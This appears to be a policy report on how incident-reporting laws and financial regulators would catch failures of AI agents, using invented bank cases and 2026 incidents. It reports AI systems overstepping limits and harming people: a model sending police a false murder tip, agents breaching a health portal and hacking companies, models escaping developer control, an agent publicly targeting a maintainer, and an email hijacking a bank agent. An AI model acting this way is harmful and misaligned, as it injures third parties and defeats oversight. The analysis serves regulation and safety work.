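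Anthropic's web form cases lead to the same result, but for a more troubling reason. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, was already on the market, so the exclusion for testing before release is a weaker argument against reporting. But the tip harmed nobody, because the police website marked it as spam. Anthropic's duty to report would therefore depend on how well a police department filters its messages. If detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person who then came to serious harm, the model's action would have led indirectly to a listed harm.

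The incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department had processed, caused no listed harm either. California's law would not cover either case, and a smaller model such as Haiku may not count as a frontier model under that law. Anthropic told the agencies concerned anyway, but none of these AI laws would clearly have penalised it for not telling them.

Companies left to decide on disclosure have done it unevenly. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta, who describe both episodes, conclude that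 no breakout has clearly met the three states' definition.

### The four cases under the AI laws

None of the four invented cases at the bank would be a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. Nobody is hurt or killed, and the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk is roughly ten thousand times the 90,000 euros in case A. The bank is also not a frontier developer, so even if one of its agents killed somebody, the duty to report would fall on the model's developer, and only if the model was large enough.

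The EU definition has no numerical threshold, so the cases need closer examination. The table shows which listed harm each case comes closest to.

| Case | Closest harm | Why it probably falls short | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: duplicate payments | Serious harm to property | The loss is small and mostly recoverable, and lost money may not count as harm to property | A loss that ruins customers or a business |
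| B: altered payout account | Serious harm to property | Staff reversed the change before any money moved | A large loss before anyone noticed |
| C: exposed customer records | Infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 3,000 records may not be "large-scale" | A much wider exposure, or a literal reading of the definition |
| D: false forms | Serious harm to a person's health | Nobody suffered because of the forms | Somebody acts on a form and seriously harms a person |

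Case C comes closest to qualifying. If the records were visible to people with no right to see them, the bank has probably infringed the GDPR, which exists to protect a fundamental right. That would be enough under the literal wording of Article 3(49). But under the Commission's draft guidance, the interference with that right must be significant and large-scale. A case involving 3,000 customers of one bank would be a weak example compared with a credit-scoring system that discriminates across a whole population.

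Even if case C were a serious incident, it is unclear who would report it. The agent handled customer files, which does not make it a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply. Article 55 could apply if the agent ran on a model with systemic risk, but the model's provider would then have to report it. The provider might have a log of the model copying files to a folder, but only the bank knows who can open that folder. Because the system is not high-risk, the AI Act does not require the bank to tell the provider what went wrong.

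Gomez and colleagues call a related problem "detection asymmetry". They argue that for most types of AI incident, early warning signs are visible almost entirely to the developer, while the people who could assess the harm never see what triggered it. When the agent is a bank's, the bank may hold more of the evidence about both the warning signs and the harm. The laws give the reporting duty to the developer because it knows the model best. This is sensible for incidents such as a model deceiving its developer, but much less so for errors such as an agent paying an invoice twice.

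### A trial of reporting criteria on ten incidents

To find out how a reporting rule that looks sound on paper can still miss the events it is meant to catch, Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They then worked through ten incidents, asking at each step whether the criteria would have triggered escalation and on what evidence, and varied the facts to see what would change the answer. The exercise tested their own framework, not the AI Act or SB 53, but it exposed weaknesses that both laws share.

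An assessor using the framework first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military systems, applies. The assessor then escalates the incident immediately, even without confirmed harm, if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or the developer's loss of control. For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier ones with the same root cause and judges them together. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of harm, whether it could spread across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems share.

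Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It also led the team to escalate the mass production of sexualised images by the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour, and psychological harm among chatbot users. However, neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. They qualified for escalation only because the team grouped many small harms together, and other assessors might have judged them differently.

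The two alerts are the most relevant to the bank. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where they found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's work, and the agent researched that person and then targeted them publicly. These resemble cases C and D. Case B might also lead to an alert, because an email that steers one bank's agent could work on another's. Case A would probably lead to nothing, because 40 small payments add up to a small loss even when the assessor groups them.

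The exercise led Gomez and colleagues to four design patterns that cause under-detection:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** The AI Act and most of SB 53 require harm first, although a developer may see a dangerous event in its own logs and never learn what happened afterwards. Case B falls outside for this reason.
- **Judging incidents one at a time.** Neither law groups related incidents as DORA does. If an agent made the same error at 500 banks, each bank's loss might look trivial.
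- **Thresholds that nobody can test in practice.** To apply the EU's fundamental rights limb, a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what infringes each one and find signs of this in its own data. California's figures are clear, but they exclude moderate harm, such as a breach that affects 10,000 people.
- **Looking for a single event.** Some harms build up slowly and have no obvious start, such as a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users. The gradual leaks of customer information that Spain's data protection authority warns about have the same character.

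Ten incidents are too few to show how often a rule would miss something, and the team assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. That incident fits the first pattern well. OpenAI's models had plainly escaped the company's control, which would have triggered immediate escalation under the framework, but under California's law it also mattered whether anybody had been hurt.

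### Few other countries have a duty of their own

Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China for duties to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Their database records 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 78 confirmed absences, where a completed search found nothing. One country can account for several records. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no such duty at all, and France and Germany had none apart from EU law, so half the sample had no duty of its own.

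Countries that were active in other areas of AI policy often had few provisions on incident reporting. Australia had 45 provisions on general-purpose AI and the UK had 44, but only two in each country concerned serious incidents. The United Arab Emirates had 32, none of them on reporting.

Most of the 27 reporting provisions are also weak. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three combine a deadline with a consequence. Two of the three are in the EU's AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force for an AI provider to report a serious incident. The UK, for example, has only a non-binding evaluation template that mentions one. So when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, no AI-specific law in Australia specified whom the company had to contact or how quickly.

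The study covers rules aimed at general-purpose AI and leaves out ordinary breach, cyber and banking laws unless they specifically address it, so AI failures may still be reported in some of the places counted among the 78 absences. An Australian bank with an exposed workspace, for example, still has to consider its privacy and prudential duties. But the absences mean that, in much of the world, those older duties are the only ones available.

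Eight of the 27 provisions send AI incidents through a reporting channel built for something else, such as financial crime, cyberattacks, privacy breaches or online safety. Seven of the eight are guidance, including Korea's for financial firms. Using an existing channel is practical because the regulator already has powers over the firms and everyone knows where to report. But the old reporting trigger still applies. If a country routes AI incidents through its cyber rules without changing them, the bank in case A can report its duplicate payments but has no duty to do so.

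Israel and India have partly avoided this problem by adapting the triggers. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority instructs firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, so it can later find the reports that involve AI. India's cyber agency requires firms to report AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws within six hours. Both changes target people who use AI to commit fraud or attacks. They would help with case B, where somebody used the bank's agent against a customer, but not with an agent that makes a mistake while doing the job the bank gave it.

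## What can regulators see, and what do they miss?

A regulator receives a report only after someone at the firm has noticed the event, found its cause and recognised it as reportable. Information about an agent's failure can be lost at any of these steps, or after the report arrives. In Case C, for example, an agent leaves customer records in a workspace that too many people can open, and nothing alerts the bank to the mistake.

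### Errors that nobody notices

Suppose the agent makes the copy on 2 March and an employee finds it on 12 October. The GDPR's 72 hours start then, so a report on 14 October is on time even though the copy sat in the workspace for 224 days. If nobody finds the copy, the 72 hours never start. This design is sensible because a deadline that ran from the event would put firms in breach of the law before they knew there was anything to report. Under the GDPR's recitals, organisations should be able to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, which partly makes up for the delay. But a data protection authority will rarely learn that a bank lacks this ability until a breach comes to light some other way.

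Agents make unnoticed errors more likely. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Staff cannot realistically check them all. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a day at 300 steps each, a person spending ten seconds on each step would need more than 800 hours to review one day's work. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) adds that the problems from an unexpected action can compound while the agent keeps working in a bank's systems.

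A bank can check an agent's results instead of its steps. This works fairly well for payments, because matching them against invoices would reveal the duplicates in case A. It works less well for case C, because an unnecessary copy of a file creates no mismatch in the accounts.

A second AI system could also monitor the first, and the FSB thinks this may sometimes be necessary. Stephen T, an independent fraud specialist who responded to the consultation, warns that a monitor built on the same or a similar model may fail in the same ways as the agent. Human approval can also fail, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. Attackers could exploit this by sending reviewers so many harmless requests that they start approving everything by reflex.

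A bank may also have agents it doesn't know about. The FSB uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees adopt without authorisation. If an employee connects such an agent to a work account, the bank probably keeps no separate record of what it does.

The number of reports a bank files is a poor guide to how safe it is. A bank that monitors its agents closely might find twelve exposed files in a year and report five, while a careless bank might find one and report it. The careful bank would look worse to the regulator because it filed five times as many reports.

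### Logs that name the wrong actor

Once the bank finds the copy, it has to work out who made it. If the agent was working under an employee's identity, the access log may contain only that employee's name. The investigator could reasonably conclude that the employee put the file in the wrong place, and the bank would then report case C as human error.

The solution is to give every agent its own identity and record whose instructions it was following. JPMorganChase recommends this kind of attribution, but in its July letter it also describes many practices for governing agents as new and not yet uniform across the industry.

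The EU AI Act's logging rules will be of limited help. They require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify fields for an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or tasks it delegates. Six months may also be too short. If an attacker starts planting false information in an agent's memory in January and the agent first acts on it in September, the bank could lawfully have deleted the January logs in July. The agents in cases A and C would not usually be high-risk systems anyway.

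A single task can involve several computers working in parallel. If their clocks disagree, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent read a malicious email before or after it changed an account. Stephen T recommends time-synchronised records that show any tampering and that an outsider can verify.

The bank may still be unable to tell from its own logs why the agent made the error. The company that supplies the model knows which version was running and whether it had changed recently. The FSB warns that suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice, and JPMorganChase says that banks' oversight of agents they buy can depend on information from the supplier. But the supplier doesn't know who could open the workspace, so neither company can explain the whole event alone.

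Sometimes the model's developer has no information about an incident. The weights of an open-weight model can be downloaded, so anyone can run it on their own servers. Matias and Zhang (2026) observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this makes it hard for the developer to see incidents. Laws that require the developer to report incidents therefore work badly for these models.

### From the bank's report to the right regulator

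Many banks seem unready to report an AI failure even when they find one. Stephen T cites a May 2026 survey in which the software company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals which AI-related risk their institution was least prepared for. Reporting an AI failure to regulators was chosen by 38%, and shutting a model down by another 34%.

More information can be lost on DORA's report form, because none of its broad types of cause is specific to agents. The bank can mention the agent in its written description, but a supervisor who wants to find every incident involving an agent must search the text of thousands of reports and hope that banks used similar words.

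Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and its messages to other agents. Forms designed for outages and hacking have no obvious place for most of these details. But a fuller report is also riskier, because it could contain customers' data or become a target for attackers.

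The report may then stay with one authority. If the bank in case C is in Frankfurt, it reports the data breach to Hesse's data protection authority. If it decides that the leak did not affect a critical service, it reports nothing under DORA. The GDPR does not require the Hessian authority to tell the banking supervisor.

DORA has better rules for sharing incident information. An authority that receives a report of a major incident must pass the details to the relevant EU financial authorities and, where appropriate, to other bodies such as the European Central Bank. But this applies only to incidents that a bank has already classified as major.

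*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU AI Act for splitting reports between national authorities and the AI Office with no mandate to consolidate or publish them. This criticism is fair but slightly overstated. National authorities must notify the European Commission of every serious incident, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission could combine the two sets of reports if it chose to.

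### One model error at 200 banks

Regulators can miss some failures even if every bank notices its own error and follows the rules. Suppose 200 banks in 20 EU countries, ten in each, pay their suppliers using similar agents built on the same model. One Sunday the model's provider releases an update, and the agents start to treat a slow payment confirmation as a failed payment and pay again.

Every bank has now made 40 duplicate payments worth 90,000 euros, as in case A, for a total of 8,000 payments worth 18 million euros. A bank doesn't have to report this under DORA if its supplier payments don't support a critical function. No personal data has leaked, and the losses are far too small and ordinary to count under the AI incident laws.

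DORA's rule on recurring incidents does not help with failures spread across several banks, because it combines only incidents at the same bank. A technology supplier can sometimes send a single report for several financial firms, but only if each firm has classified the incident as major.

The banks could still tell their supervisors voluntarily. If one in ten did, each of the 20 supervisors would receive one report on average and would probably treat it as a local bookkeeping problem.

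| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank | Its own 40 duplicates | The duplicates at the other 199 banks |
| The companies that sell the agents | Complaints from some of their customers | Errors at banks that did not complain, or that bought from a competitor |
| The model's provider | Perhaps a rise in repeated payment requests | Which payments were duplicates |
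| A software firm that supplies 60 of the banks | Double payments from many of them | That AI agents made the payments |
| A national supervisor | Perhaps one voluntary report | The reports to the other 19 supervisors |

The software firm may well be the first to notice a pattern, and it has no duty to tell a financial regulator.

A loss of 18 million euros across 200 banks doesn't threaten any of them, and they could recover most of it. A supervisor would be more concerned that one company's update changed how all 200 made payments, because the next update might affect something more important than suppliers' invoices.

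The FSB warns that firms relying on common models may behave in similar ways, which could amplify stress in markets. The Dubai Financial Services Authority says in *Frontier and agentic AI* (autumn 2026) that a varied set of direct suppliers can hide dependence on the same models, and that no single firm or country can fully assess the risk. In the example, a supervisor who asked the banks where they had bought their agents might get 30 different answers and never learn that all the agents used the same model.

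Shared causes are even harder to find when agents deal with one another. If a customer's shopping agent negotiates with a shop's sales agent and a bank's payments agent settles the bill, no single organisation controls all three. The Gradient Institute's *New report on risks and controls for AI agents* argues that this creates risks that none of the organisations can fully see or manage alone. Stephen T notes a similar problem with fraud, where an agent's activity can look low-risk to each bank it deals with but high-risk to anyone who could see all of it.

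### What supervisors learn without a report

Supervisors can also learn about failures from sources other than incident reports. Inspections probably give them the best view, because they can demand records that a firm would never have volunteered. APRA learned about weak controls over agents by examining a group of large firms. Supervisors can also ask to see what a firm tells its board. The FSB lists failures and the steps taken to fix them among the information that boards receive, so an inspector who read those papers might find case A even if the bank had no duty to report it.

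Inspectors need to know what to ask for, and guidance on agents is uneven. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, published an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026, as the trade association GFMA (2026) notes in its response to the FSB. But in April 2026 the three US banking agencies left agentic AI out of their revised guidance on model risk, which covers how banks should test, document and monitor the models they rely on. Examiners can still criticise a US bank for managing an agent badly, because general rules on safe and sound banking apply to any technology. However, they have less of an agreed standard for what records the bank should keep, so two examiners could ask for quite different things.

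Surveys are quicker and cover more firms, but they mostly measure how widely firms use AI. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported actively using agents, including 29% who were still running pilots, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. A regulator could ask firms how often their agents had failed, but firms could report only the failures they had noticed. Firms may also not understand their systems well; in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% said they only partially understood the AI they used.

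In Australia, APRA and the markets regulator ASIC also held nine roundtables in June and July 2026 with more than 380 organisations, including some suppliers of services to financial firms. Their report, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), says participants worried that problems at common suppliers could turn isolated incidents into disruption across the sector. Participants also thought that unclear rules about who should escalate an incident could do as much damage as a technical weakness. Meetings like these let regulators hear about problems that no single firm has to report. But firms have reason not to describe their own mistakes in front of competitors, and the published summary gives no figures on agent failures.

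Complaints, news coverage and voluntary disclosure fill some of the remaining gaps. Complaints can reveal purchases that the fraud statistics leave out. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode, and Google disclosed its model's break-ins, only after journalists took an interest. These sources work best for strange or alarming events, and journalists are unlikely to write about routine errors such as a bank paying a supplier twice.

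### What financial authorities said about agents in 2026

The FSB was the most active of the international bodies. Its June draft warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly enough. The final guidance came out on 15 October, with stronger recommendations on agents after comments on the draft, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, and for firms to define clearly when an agent must seek human approval.

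Approval triggers could also help with detection, because they would create a record each time an agent reached a limit. They would not reveal mistakes that an agent made within its limits. For example, if a bank required approval only for payments above 5,000 euros, a duplicate in case A would need approval only if it was more than twice the average.

The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", a description JPMorganChase had advised against in July. In the final guidance, the FSB instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is sensible for incident reporting too, since a bank that thinks of an agent as an employee may be quicker to record the agent's mistakes as human error.

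Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". The letter was mainly about cyberattacks, but the same preparation would help if a faulty model update caused the disruption.

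None of these statements created a new duty to report. The FSB describes its sound practices as a menu for firms to choose from, not an international standard, and the Dubai paper says it does not change any supervisory requirement. The statements may still improve reporting indirectly, because a firm that keeps a proper list of its agents and their permissions is more likely to notice when an agent goes wrong.

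### What the public counts show

The public has even less information than regulators and relies mostly on databases of news stories. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. A separate OECD monitor shows a sharper increase since January 2025. Both databases cover AI of all kinds, so neither counts agent failures alone.

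The rise does not show that AI became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024 and the chance of a report stayed the same, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that harm per use fell by about 22%. The fall would be larger if journalists also became more interested in AI failures. But if most harm went unreported in both years, the figures would be weak evidence of how harm per use changed.

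Database entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Most of the difference came from a few entries that each described many people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Neither the increase in entries nor the increase in estimated cases reliably measures how much the problem grew.

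The OECD's monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its entry *Global Regulators Warn of Risks from Agentic AI in Finance*, whose text is partly AI-generated, classifies the FSB's warning about agents as an "AI Hazard" and states that the warning describes no actual harm. This follows the monitor's definitions, but it means that the combined count of incidents and hazards can rise when regulators talk more about agents, even if no agent has failed.

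News databases tend to overrepresent sudden, dramatic events covered by the English-language press and to miss slow or widely spread harm. The duplicate payments at 200 banks would probably not appear in either database. The Agent Incident Registry is more useful for studying agents because it records what each agent did, though it too depends on what becomes public.

Official statistics could avoid some of these problems, but it is unclear whether any regulator counts reports involving agents separately. Regulators publish broader figures. Australia's privacy regulator, for example, divides data breaches into malicious or criminal attacks, human error and system faults, and an agent's mistake could end up under any of the three. DORA requires the EU's financial authorities to publish yearly figures on major incidents, which leave out minor ones.

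California will produce the first official summary of incidents under one of the new American AI laws. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. The first report could be very short, because most events count under the law only if they cause a lot of harm.

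## How could the reporting rules be changed, and at what cost?

Most reform proposals would change only one or two parts of a notification duty, so each would help with some agent failures and leave others unreported. Legislators and regulators could name new kinds of reportable event, lower the severity threshold, ask for different information, or give firms a safer way to report. The table shows what five such changes could add to existing duties in the four cases at the bank.

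| Change | Part of the duty | Cases it could bring to a regulator | Cases it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name AI-related events in existing rules | Trigger | B, on the Israeli or Indian model | A, C and D, unless regulators also name agents' own errors |
| Require near-miss reports and cover testing | Trigger and severity threshold | B, and sometimes C and D, if the duty covers banks | A |
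| Judge small events together, or set a tolerance for errors | Severity threshold | A | B, C and D as single events |
| Add agent details to report forms | Content of the report | None by itself | Any case that is not already reportable |
| Create a confidential channel | Recipient and legal consequences | Any of the four, if somebody chooses to report it | Any that nobody reports |

### Naming AI in existing rules

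Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has added suspicious uses of generative AI and deepfakes to an existing reporting channel. According to Barnea Jaffa Lande's *New Israeli Regulatory Requirement*, a bank should file a report even if it is not the target, for example when a customer sends money to a deepfake investment scam. The authority had found no evidence of widespread abuse in Israel, but wanted firms to prepare for schemes like one in Hong Kong, where fraudsters used deepfakes to open accounts at 30 banks.

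The US equivalent is FinCEN's search term for deepfake fraud, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) describes. The term created no new duty to report, but it made such cases easier to find in a system that received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

India's decision to name AI-assisted exploitation among reportable events may make little practical difference. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) lists prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data among the risks to firms' own AI systems, but its passage on reporting only restates the existing six-hour deadline.

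Both countries chose their wording with criminals and attackers in mind, so it would help only with case B. A banking supervisor could use broader wording, such as "a payment, account change or disclosure that an AI agent made outside its task". That would cover cases A, B and C, and adding a phrase about other organisations' systems would also cover case D.

Broader wording would require the bank to know that an agent was responsible, which may be impossible if logs are missing. The bank would also have to report a duplicate payment by an agent but not the same mistake by a clerk. A supervisor could defend that difference for a few years, while agents are new and it knows little about how they fail, but would find it hard to justify permanently.

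### Near misses, tests and internal use

GovAI, a research organisation, argues in its September 2026 policy brief for broader reporting duties and for independent investigations of events that are serious enough. It uses the example of the break-in at Hugging Face, after which a limited, voluntary investigation identified concrete lessons for making AI systems safer but left important questions open.

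Two of the brief's seven recommendations would require developers to report more events, including near misses and incidents that their models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of "safe harbours", which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and somebody would check that they had done so and share the lessons across the industry.

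Depending on how legislators defined a near miss, these changes could have made several of 2026's events reportable, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. However, GovAI's proposals are for frontier AI developers, and the bank is not one. Matias and Zhang would spread reporting across the whole deployment supply chain and judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of these. Under that approach, a bank whose agent could change payout accounts unsupervised might have to report the agent's failures even if it ran on a small model.

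If banks had to report near misses, case B would be an obvious candidate. Case C would qualify if the records had been open to outsiders but nobody had looked at them. Case D would qualify only if the rule counted possible harm to other people, such as a wrongful arrest after a false police tip. Case A fits worst because the duplicate payments caused an actual loss, though a small one. The bank would have to report it only if the regulator counted the larger loss that could have occurred if nobody had stopped the agent.

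Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in the AI rules of the twenty jurisdictions they examined. The EU's voluntary code of practice defines near misses, but the provider decides whether one seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Even if the provider decides that it does, the AI Office may learn of it through an update to a safety document instead of an incident report. A stricter duty is possible, since Australia's security standard for banks already covers incidents that could have had a material effect but did not.

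The main argument for collecting reports of near misses is that serious accidents are too rare for regulators to learn much from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. It cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and about 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The ratio may be different for AI agents, but a regulator that receives reports only of serious harm is probably missing most of the warnings.

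### Counting small errors together

DORA already requires most banks to combine incidents that share a cause, and legislators could add a similar rule to the AI incident laws. Gomez and colleagues propose going further for harms that build up without a single identifiable event. A company would monitor how often a problem occurs and report when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Their main example is psychological harm among chatbot users. They take the idea partly from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when those losses exceed a set tolerance.

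The method suits case A well. Suppose the bank's agent makes 500 payments a day, and one payment in 1,000 is normally a duplicate. The bank would expect one duplicate every two days. In case A it had 40 duplicates in three days, about 27 times the normal rate. If the reporting tolerance were five times the normal rate, three duplicates in one day would trigger a report.

That daily test would be too sensitive. If duplicates occurred independently, chance alone would produce three or more on about four working days a year. Over a five-day week, the same tolerance would set the limit at 13 duplicates. Chance would almost never produce that many, but the agent in case A would still reach the limit around the end of its first day. The limit would apply regardless of the total value of the payments.

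A tolerance would also help when one faulty update affects 200 banks. Each bank would exceed its own tolerance in the same week, so a supervisor responsible for ten of them would receive ten similar reports instead of perhaps one. Somebody would still have to compare reports across countries. Schwab and colleagues found no AI instrument that makes a body responsible for putting this information together, because every duty they examined requires one organisation to report on what it controls.

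The main weakness of tolerances is the lack of baselines. Gomez and colleagues say companies need agreed categories of harm, then continuous monitoring, before anyone can set sensible tolerances. Otherwise, each company in effect chooses its own tolerance, and a bank with an unreliable agent could treat a high error rate as normal and report nothing until the rate rose even higher. Tolerances also help little in cases B, C and D, where a single event may matter a great deal.

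### Adding agent details to report forms

Better forms would make the reports regulators receive more useful, though they would not make any of the four cases reportable. Pustozerova and colleagues propose elements that separate what an agent was able to do from what it did. A form would record how much autonomy the agent's designers allowed and how much it exercised, and which tools were available and which it used. It would also record whose identity the agent had and who delegated the task to it.

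In case B, a supervisor would learn from these details that the agent could change payout accounts without approval, that it had read an email from outside the bank, and that it then used the editing tool. A form that recorded only "unauthorised change to a customer record" would leave all of this out. In case D, the delegation record could show whether an employee had asked the agent to submit forms or only to look something up.

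The full list would be a lot of work to complete, and it even includes all the text a model produces while reasoning. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory, and warn that too much administrative work could cause further failures. They designed their proposal for security incidents, though they think the description of the agent could be useful for other kinds. A sensible start would be a checkbox for "AI agent involved", fields for the model's name and version, and a few categories for what went wrong. FinCEN's deepfake label suggests that a regulator can add something this simple without new legislation.

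### A confidential channel on the aviation model

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim note that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has found hazards that other sources missed. In their view, it succeeded partly because NASA does not regulate airlines and partly because the FAA involved the industry early in the design.

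The Federal Railroad Administration later set up a similar system for railways, also with NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they considered it ineffective. Legal protection and a trusted operator were evidently not enough to get most companies to take part.

AI developers might be as reluctant as the railways. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete fiercely and have been unwilling to share technical information, and that the industry has almost none of the unions that help run some of the FAA's other programmes. Banks may be better candidates because they already have close relationships with supervisors and share some information about fraud. A bank also loses little commercially by admitting that an agent paid an invoice twice.

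A confidential channel could accept reports of all four cases, and it would be most useful for case D because the bank has almost no other reason to report it. An employee who noticed the false forms could describe them without exposing the bank to punishment. But once the channel's operator had removed the names, the supervisor might learn that banks' agents were submitting false forms but not which bank to inspect. Like other voluntary reports, these could not be used to measure how often agents fail.

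Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people who work with AI, and reports from the public. They found that relying on voluntary reporting in American healthcare had led to missed incidents and data that researchers could not compare. EU aviation law already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law also requires authorities to remove identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes.

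Public reports could help with case D if the outside organisation realised that an agent had sent the forms. The moderator of the German wiki took the agents' edits for spam, so a public channel would probably not have revealed them at first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider and only 10% told a government agency. A public channel would therefore work better if companies also had to pass on serious complaints.

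### Too many reports and too few people to read them

The strongest objection to most of these changes is that regulators already receive many reports of little value. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator said that it was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that they had nothing to report. The European Banking Authority revised its guidelines on payment incidents in 2021 partly to reduce the number of operational incidents that firms reported. Case A is a minor operational incident of this kind. The EU also plans to require fewer reports of data breaches.

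Near-miss reporting could make the problem much worse. Suppose 200 banks each have ten harmful agent errors a year, and near misses are 300 times as common. The banks would file 600,000 near-miss reports a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time, not counting any investigation. An important warning could easily go unread, and the staff who write the reports would have less time to fix the agents.

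Reformers can reply that near misses and emergencies could be reported differently. A bank could send a quarterly table of minor agent errors, sorted by type, and report immediately only if an error exceeded a set tolerance or revealed a weakness that other banks might share. Two hundred banks would then send 800 tables a year. Regulators could also use AI to sort longer reports, although Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit an agent that files or analyses reports.

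Regulators would still need more staff. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists government resourcing among the conditions for useful reporting. Without it, a broader duty could lead the public to believe that regulators are monitoring AI agent failures when nobody has read the reports.

There is some evidence that mandatory reporting is worth its cost. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study that found that requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it discouraged unsafe practices. The result concerns incidents that expose people to identity theft, so it supports requiring reports of case C more than of case A.

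### Overlapping deadlines

A global bank may already have to report one incident to several authorities at once. A separate AI reporting duty would give the bank another form and another deadline while its specialists are trying to stop the agent. Different definitions could also lead the bank to call the same event a security incident in one report and a processing error in another.

This is a good argument against a separate agent report for banks, but a weak one against adding agent details to existing forms. A shared entry point for reports would also help. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of railway accidents, environmental damage and other events, and sends each to the appropriate agency. A similar centre for digital incidents could accept one description of case C and pass it to both the data protection authority and the banking supervisor.

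Longer deadlines are another possible change, but delay has drawbacks too. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings with the Australian government before finishing its own investigation. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice that the company can correct later. The GDPR and DORA already allow something similar.

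### Legal exposure and leaks

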